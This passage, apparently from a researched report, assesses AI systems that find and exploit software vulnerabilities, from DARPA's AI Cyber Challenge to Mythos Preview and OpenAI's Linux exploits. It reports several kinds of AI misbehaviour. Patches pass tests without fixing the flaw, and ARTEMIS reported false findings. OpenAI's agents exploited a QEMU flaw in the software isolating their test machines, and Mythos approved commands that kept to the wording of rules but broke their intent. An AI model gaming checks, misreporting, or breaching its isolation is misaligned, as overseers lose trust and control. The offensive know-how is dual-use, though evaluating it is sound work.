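| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | 83.8% | No |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | 79.2% | After phase 3 of 7 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | 31.7% | After phase 4 of 7 |

The scores don't show that combining many methods is the best design. Team Atlanta spent the most and built most of its lead after its closest competitors' systems had stopped working. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points, and its bad patches came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. Theori's RoboDuck earned the most points for finding Java vulnerabilities, nearly all of which came early, while most systems were still running. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, came second in points for proofs but earned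 only 14.2 for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them.

### What the final showed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA first said there were 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. The correction raises the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

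In the semifinal, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The systems surely improved a lot in the year before the final, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had triggered itself, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per "competition task" must refer to something smaller than a challenge, so it isn't the cost of finding and fixing a vulnerability. Team Atlanta used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credits, or roughly $103,000, which is nearly $2,000 for each of the 53 challenges. Dividing Team Atlanta's spending among all seven teams' attempts at all 53 challenges, and counting the other teams' spending as zero, still gives $279 an attempt.

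To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges, under easier conditions than the finalists had. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java). The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed. Many of these required an input that had a complicated format or satisfied a logical condition, which random changes rarely produce. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges based on a code change. This supports the idea behind Big Sleep's approach, that a model does much better when told where to start.

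The comparison can't show which technique found each flaw, because the systems mixed several methods and kept incomplete logs. But most teams had improved their fuzzers only by adding language models, so the models are the most likely explanation.

The patches were less impressive than the figure of 43 suggests. Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a crashing input for every planted flaw. Using a model from early 2025, it patched 53 of the 63 flaws well enough to pass the automatic tests. Two reviewers then read the 53 patches and found problems in 20. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, some repaired only one route to the flaw, and a few introduced new bugs. The best finalists did better, but roughly one in six of Team Atlanta's patches was still inaccurate.

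Newer models have the same weakness. The 26% rate of full repair comes from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 1Password study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet that tested two 2026 models on six serious and complex flaws. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. These flaws were harder than typical ones, so the rate is probably higher for routine repairs.

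The contest also uncovered previously unknown flaws in the original software. DARPA counted 18 flaws and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws across ten projects, 12 of them patched. These discoveries are stronger evidence of usefulness than finding the planted flaws, though newer models have since found far more.

The ban on human help applied only while the systems were running. People had already prepared each program so that it would build, and had supplied the harnesses that feed it test inputs. Five challenges lacked these harnesses and didn't count towards the scores. In general use, either the system or a person would have to do this preparation.

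DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source and offered another $1.4 million for using the technology in critical infrastructure. The systems have been hard to adopt because the teams built them for large cloud clusters that a volunteer project can't afford. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, adapted Atlantis to run outside such clusters, and its developers reported ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

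### The burden on maintainers

Large companies can now find flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers can fix them. FFmpeg's developers made this complaint about Google in late 2025, after Big Sleep reported a flaw in FFmpeg's support for a video format from 1990s computer games. Google's products rely on FFmpeg, and the developers thought such a rich company should send patches or money with its reports. They dismissed reports about such obscure code as "CVE slop".

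They were right about the money but less convincing about the flaw. An attacker chooses which file to send, so even a format that almost nobody uses can be exploited. Keeping quiet about the flaw wouldn't have made FFmpeg's users safer, since attackers can search the same code. But volunteers who spend an hour on this flaw can't spend it on a more serious one, and Google had far more control over how many reports it sent than FFmpeg had over how many it received.

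Google has largely conceded that AI-generated findings strain maintainers' resources. Kilian and Ingram (2026), who both work at Google, write in *From Finding to Fixing* that finding more vulnerabilities increases the burden on maintainers, and they propose automated patches as the remedy. Google also joined other donors in giving $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. The company says in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that the money should help maintainers deal with "a flood of AI-generated findings".

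Patches help maintainers only if they're correct. More than a third of Claude Code's patches that pass a project's tests are wrong. At that rate, the maintainer still has to study each patch closely, and a plausible wrong patch can take longer to reject than a plausible wrong report. Newer agents should have a lower error rate, but organizations that find vulnerabilities could help more by having their own engineers check patches before sending them.

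Google has had the same problem with the bug reports it receives. By March 2026, Chrome had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025. In response, Google automated its sorting of reports and changed its reward programme to favour those that added to what its own systems were finding, neither of which FFmpeg can easily do.

### Are the flaws that AI finds more serious?

AI appears to find many serious flaws, which helps justify this work. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers for Google, found that half of the vulnerabilities likely discovered by AI allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Remote code execution means that an attacker can run programs on somebody else's machine from a distance.

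The group also rated the risk of each vulnerability. Markovic (2026) reports the shares rated low and medium risk in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, and Antipov (2026) reports the share rated high risk in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*.

| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| High | 4% | 3% |

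So AI's discoveries are much less likely to be low-risk and more likely to be medium-risk, but hardly more likely to be high-risk. The result is therefore less alarming than the figure for remote code execution suggests.

Google thinks much of the difference comes from where people aim the agents. Researchers tend to point them at important infrastructure and security boundaries, where any flaw is likely to matter. A fair test would compare people and AI systems searching the same software.

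AI's discoveries are also hard to identify because CVE records have no standard label for them, so the group calls them "likely" AI-discovered. Finders have more reason to publicize AI's role in a serious discovery than in a trivial one, so a sample that depends on public credit would lean towards serious flaws. Cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE, so those flaws don't appear in the records.

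One oddity of the comparison group, its many Linux kernel entries, matters little. About 5,000 of the roughly 60,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026 mention the Linux kernel, and automatic assignment of CVEs can inflate such counts. Removing those 5,000 would raise the 26% only to about 28%, even if none of them allowed remote code execution and AI found none of them.

Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of all the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, while VulnCheck's figure for AI-assisted discoveries was 1.3%. The two organisations are probably counting different things, since VulnCheck's rate for all vulnerabilities was also about 1.3%. The gap therefore doesn't show that attackers prefer flaws found by AI.

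Google has one clear case of attackers exploiting a flaw that AI found. Hacktron's agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. BeyondTrust released a fix in early February 2026. Within four days of the public disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, and five more followed within seven days. Google describes such cases as an early indicator, not yet a trend (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

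## Academic tests and general-purpose AI models

XBOW, Big Sleep and DARPA's finalists all put a language model inside software designed for security work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also used their own models to find serious software flaws. Anthropic did so with little more than a general coding agent and a short request. If a general model with simple tools can find and exploit flaws, it is unclear what a specialised system such as XBOW adds.

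Better models probably explain most of the progress since 2024. A good harness still seems to help a lot when a task lasts many hours, or when no ready-made tool can check whether an attack worked. Few tests cleanly separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, though.

### The first academic tests

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) reports a test of a GPT-4 agent on 15 one-day vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. So it could often write an attack once it knew what the flaw was, but it could hardly ever identify the flaw itself. The sample was very small and included only flaws that the researchers could reproduce, which ruled out closed-source products. Still, the 87% success rate pointed to a real danger, because attackers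 can read the same descriptions before users install the fix.

Models then improved quickly. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, for a simple harness called CyAgent. It solved 22.5% of the puzzles with OpenAI's o3-mini and 55% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a difference due to the model, since the harness was the same.

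CyberGym, a harder benchmark, uses known vulnerabilities in real software. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, its previous leading model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin and colleagues also ran a much more realistic test of ten security professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Everyone started with an ordinary student's access. The professionals each received $2,000 for up to ten hours of work.

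The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that hands tasks to sub-agents and writes new instructions for each one. It keeps notes so that it can clear its memory and continue working, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran two versions for 16 hours each and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

Each participant's score was

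$$S=\sum_i (TC_i + W_i),$$

where $TC_i$ is the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting flaw $i$, and $W_i$ is its severity, from 1 for a flaw of purely informational interest to 8 for a critical one. Participants who confirmed that a flaw existed but didn't exploit it got a lower difficulty score.

| Participant | Rank (of 15) | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
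| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings, so its second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. The winner had scouted the network from outside before receiving a machine to work on.

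But the formula doesn't penalize false positives, which were ARTEMIS's main weakness. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 69 were valid. One version of ARTEMIS got 2 of its 11 findings wrong, and the other got 5 of 11 wrong. In one case, the server accepted ARTEMIS's request but sent it back to the login page, and ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

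ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS reported only minor faults in the same page and moved on. Text commands helped it in one case, where modern browsers would not open an old server's outdated page. The people who tried that server gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke in.

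When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so the hard part, as in the 2024 test, was finding where to look.

Lin and colleagues advertise a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, compared with $60 for a professional, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour, and the $18 version came seventh. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the time a researcher spent watching the agents throughout in case they did damage. However, the professionals in the study earned roughly $200 an hour, so ARTEMIS may well be cheaper than hiring people for a short engagement.

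The three agents that used GPT-5 offer the most useful comparison of what a harness adds. They scored 53.2, 38.6 and 19.4. On Cybench, however, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the puzzles and CyAgent solved 45.9%, both using GPT-5, a gap that Lin and colleagues put down to chance. A harness can't give a model knowledge it lacks, but it can keep the model organised on a large network for ten hours, whereas Codex reported that it had finished in under 20 minutes.

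Some of ARTEMIS's advantage came from the fact that Claude Code refused to do the task, while ARTEMIS had no refusals using the same underlying model. The results come from single runs by researchers testing their own harness, with models that are now well out of date.

The test also lacked real defenders. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

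### Mythos Preview and a one-paragraph request

Mythos Preview is the best evidence that an elaborate harness may be unnecessary. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started Claude Code, and gave it a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program" (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, Anthropic started each agent on a different file, beginning with those the model rated most promising. A final agent then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

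Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In an Anthropic test, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic reran the test.

Mythos Preview also found new flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

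Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because they're easy to check. A standard tool detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, with almost no false positives. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. A simple harness was enough partly because a good validator for memory errors already existed. Web applications have no equivalent, so XBOW had to write its own validators.

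A crash detector also doesn't show how serious a bug is. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed, but Carlini and colleagues doubted it would be easy to turn into a working attack.

Outside experts checked the model's severity ratings for Anthropic and agreed exactly with them in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic suggested from this that it had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. In April, outsiders couldn't check most of Anthropic's claims, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details. The estimate was too optimistic, as reviewers of the larger set that Anthropic published in May rejected many of the model's high and critical ratings.

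### OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the company's largest published search, which used a general approach on a much bigger scale. The aim was to find flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain root access, meaning complete control of the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system used in most cloud servers and in Android phones.

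Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, describes the stages:

1. Scouting agents picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security.
2. Other agents read that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each bug on an isolated virtual machine, and reproduced 1,724 of them (75%) in 30 hours.
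4. Exploit-writing agents attacked machines with the standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits, which came from 948 distinct flaws.
5. Agents wrote a patch for each flaw.

The models cost $1,213,430 to run, or about $1,280 per flaw. Contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind, according to *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), published by the Russian technology site OpenNET. OpenAI's cost figure excludes the labour of the security researchers who review every exploit and patch, which must be considerable for 948 flaws.

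An exploit that opens a root session is hard to fake, but it may not use the flaw being tested. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root through a different zero-day. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the right flaw. The agents also found a flaw in QEMU, the software that isolated the test machines, and wrote an exploit for it. They reported it, but anyone who runs such agents can't assume the isolation will hold.

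The attacks were local, so an attacker would already need an account on the machine, and they worked mainly against ordinary desktop settings. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the root exploits, about 2%, succeeded in the hardened environment of kernelCTF, Google's contest for attacks on the Linux kernel, which shows how much good settings can help. But specialists entering that contest had managed only 26 root exploits in all of 2026, so one automated run nearly matched their total for the year.

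Sources disagree about which model did this. Markovic describes an upcoming one, OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, and OpenAI refers to "our cyber model". OpenAI divided the work among specialised agents and added checks between the stages, much as XBOW does, rather than giving a general model a one-paragraph request. The run shows that a model developer can build its own strong harness, which may threaten XBOW's business more than models that need no harness.

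### The AI Security Institute's test networks

Finding a flaw in one program is only part of breaking into an organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the other steps on simulated networks, where a model has to move from machine to machine until it controls the whole system. The first simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

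In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that this network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos later completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, also in 3 of 10 runs.

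The institute then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on their own in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which XBOW's researchers had used to break into Chrome just months earlier, in August, never solved it.

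Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. It could still fail sometimes, since a model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$). But the result is a large improvement on 3 in 10, and the network was harder.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. A real team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it during those five hours, but the test doesn't show how often that would happen.

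Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that both governments and criminals had begun to use AI in their operations, citing reports by Anthropic and OpenAI. Because attackers were succeeding with AI while leading models scored around 50% or less on several benchmarks, they concluded that the benchmarks were missing important parts of real attacks. They may be right, but an attacker can also try many targets and needs only a few successes, so attackers could do a lot of damage even with a model that has a mediocre score. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

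### What XBOW adds to a model

XBOW argued for the value of its harness in May 2026, after Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports tests on open-source web applications with known flaws. An agent passed only if it found and proved a flaw within 80 actions, such as running a script. XBOW sells the harness and owns the benchmark, so its choice of tests and its interpretation of the results both deserve some suspicion.

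XBOW's agents missed 42% fewer flaws with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. A reduction of that size would turn a miss rate of 50% into 29%, for example. When both models also had the source code, the reduction was 55%. This is strong evidence that the model matters, because XBOW changed only the model and kept the rest of its system the same. The comparison doesn't show how much XBOW's system adds, which would require running the same model without it.

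Ziegler's main argument for the harness comes from another test, which removed either the source code or access to the running site. Performance dropped more without the site, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. Ziegler calls access to the running site XBOW's "value proposition". But plenty of simpler agents can use a running application. Codex did so on XBOW's 104 scenarios with good results, and Anthropic's simple setup let Mythos Preview run each program it examined. The test is a good reason to let an agent test its ideas on a live target, but a customer doesn't necessarily need XBOW for that.

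The better argument for XBOW is safety. A customer who lets an agent attack a live online shop doesn't want it to delete orders. When XBOW asked models to judge whether borderline commands were safe to run, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 81.2%. The much smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, though XBOW had tuned the instructions for it. Mythos Preview tended to permit commands that followed the wording of the rules but violated their intent. So it helps to have something other than the attacking model decide what it may do, because the model that is best at attacking may be poor at judging safety.

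Mythos Preview also judged findings literally. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but sometimes threw out real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria.

Mythos was not the best value. Anthropic expected to charge five times as much for it as for an Opus model, and Ziegler found that other models did better on XBOW's benchmarks at equal cost. Letting GPT-5.5 work for longer often made more sense. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, also reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security benchmarks. XBOW can therefore also sell its ability to switch between companies' models when one becomes cheaper or better, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have an obvious reason to prefer their own.

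All the evidence here about XBOW's harness predates GPT-6 Astra. Settling whether the harness still helps would take an independent test that gives XBOW and a plain coding agent the same current model, budget and live targets, then counts missed flaws, false positives and damage to the sites. The ARTEMIS results suggest that the harness would matter most on large, messy systems. But ARTEMIS's biggest advantages over Codex were persistence and organisation, and newer models can already keep working for hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over a whole network without human help.
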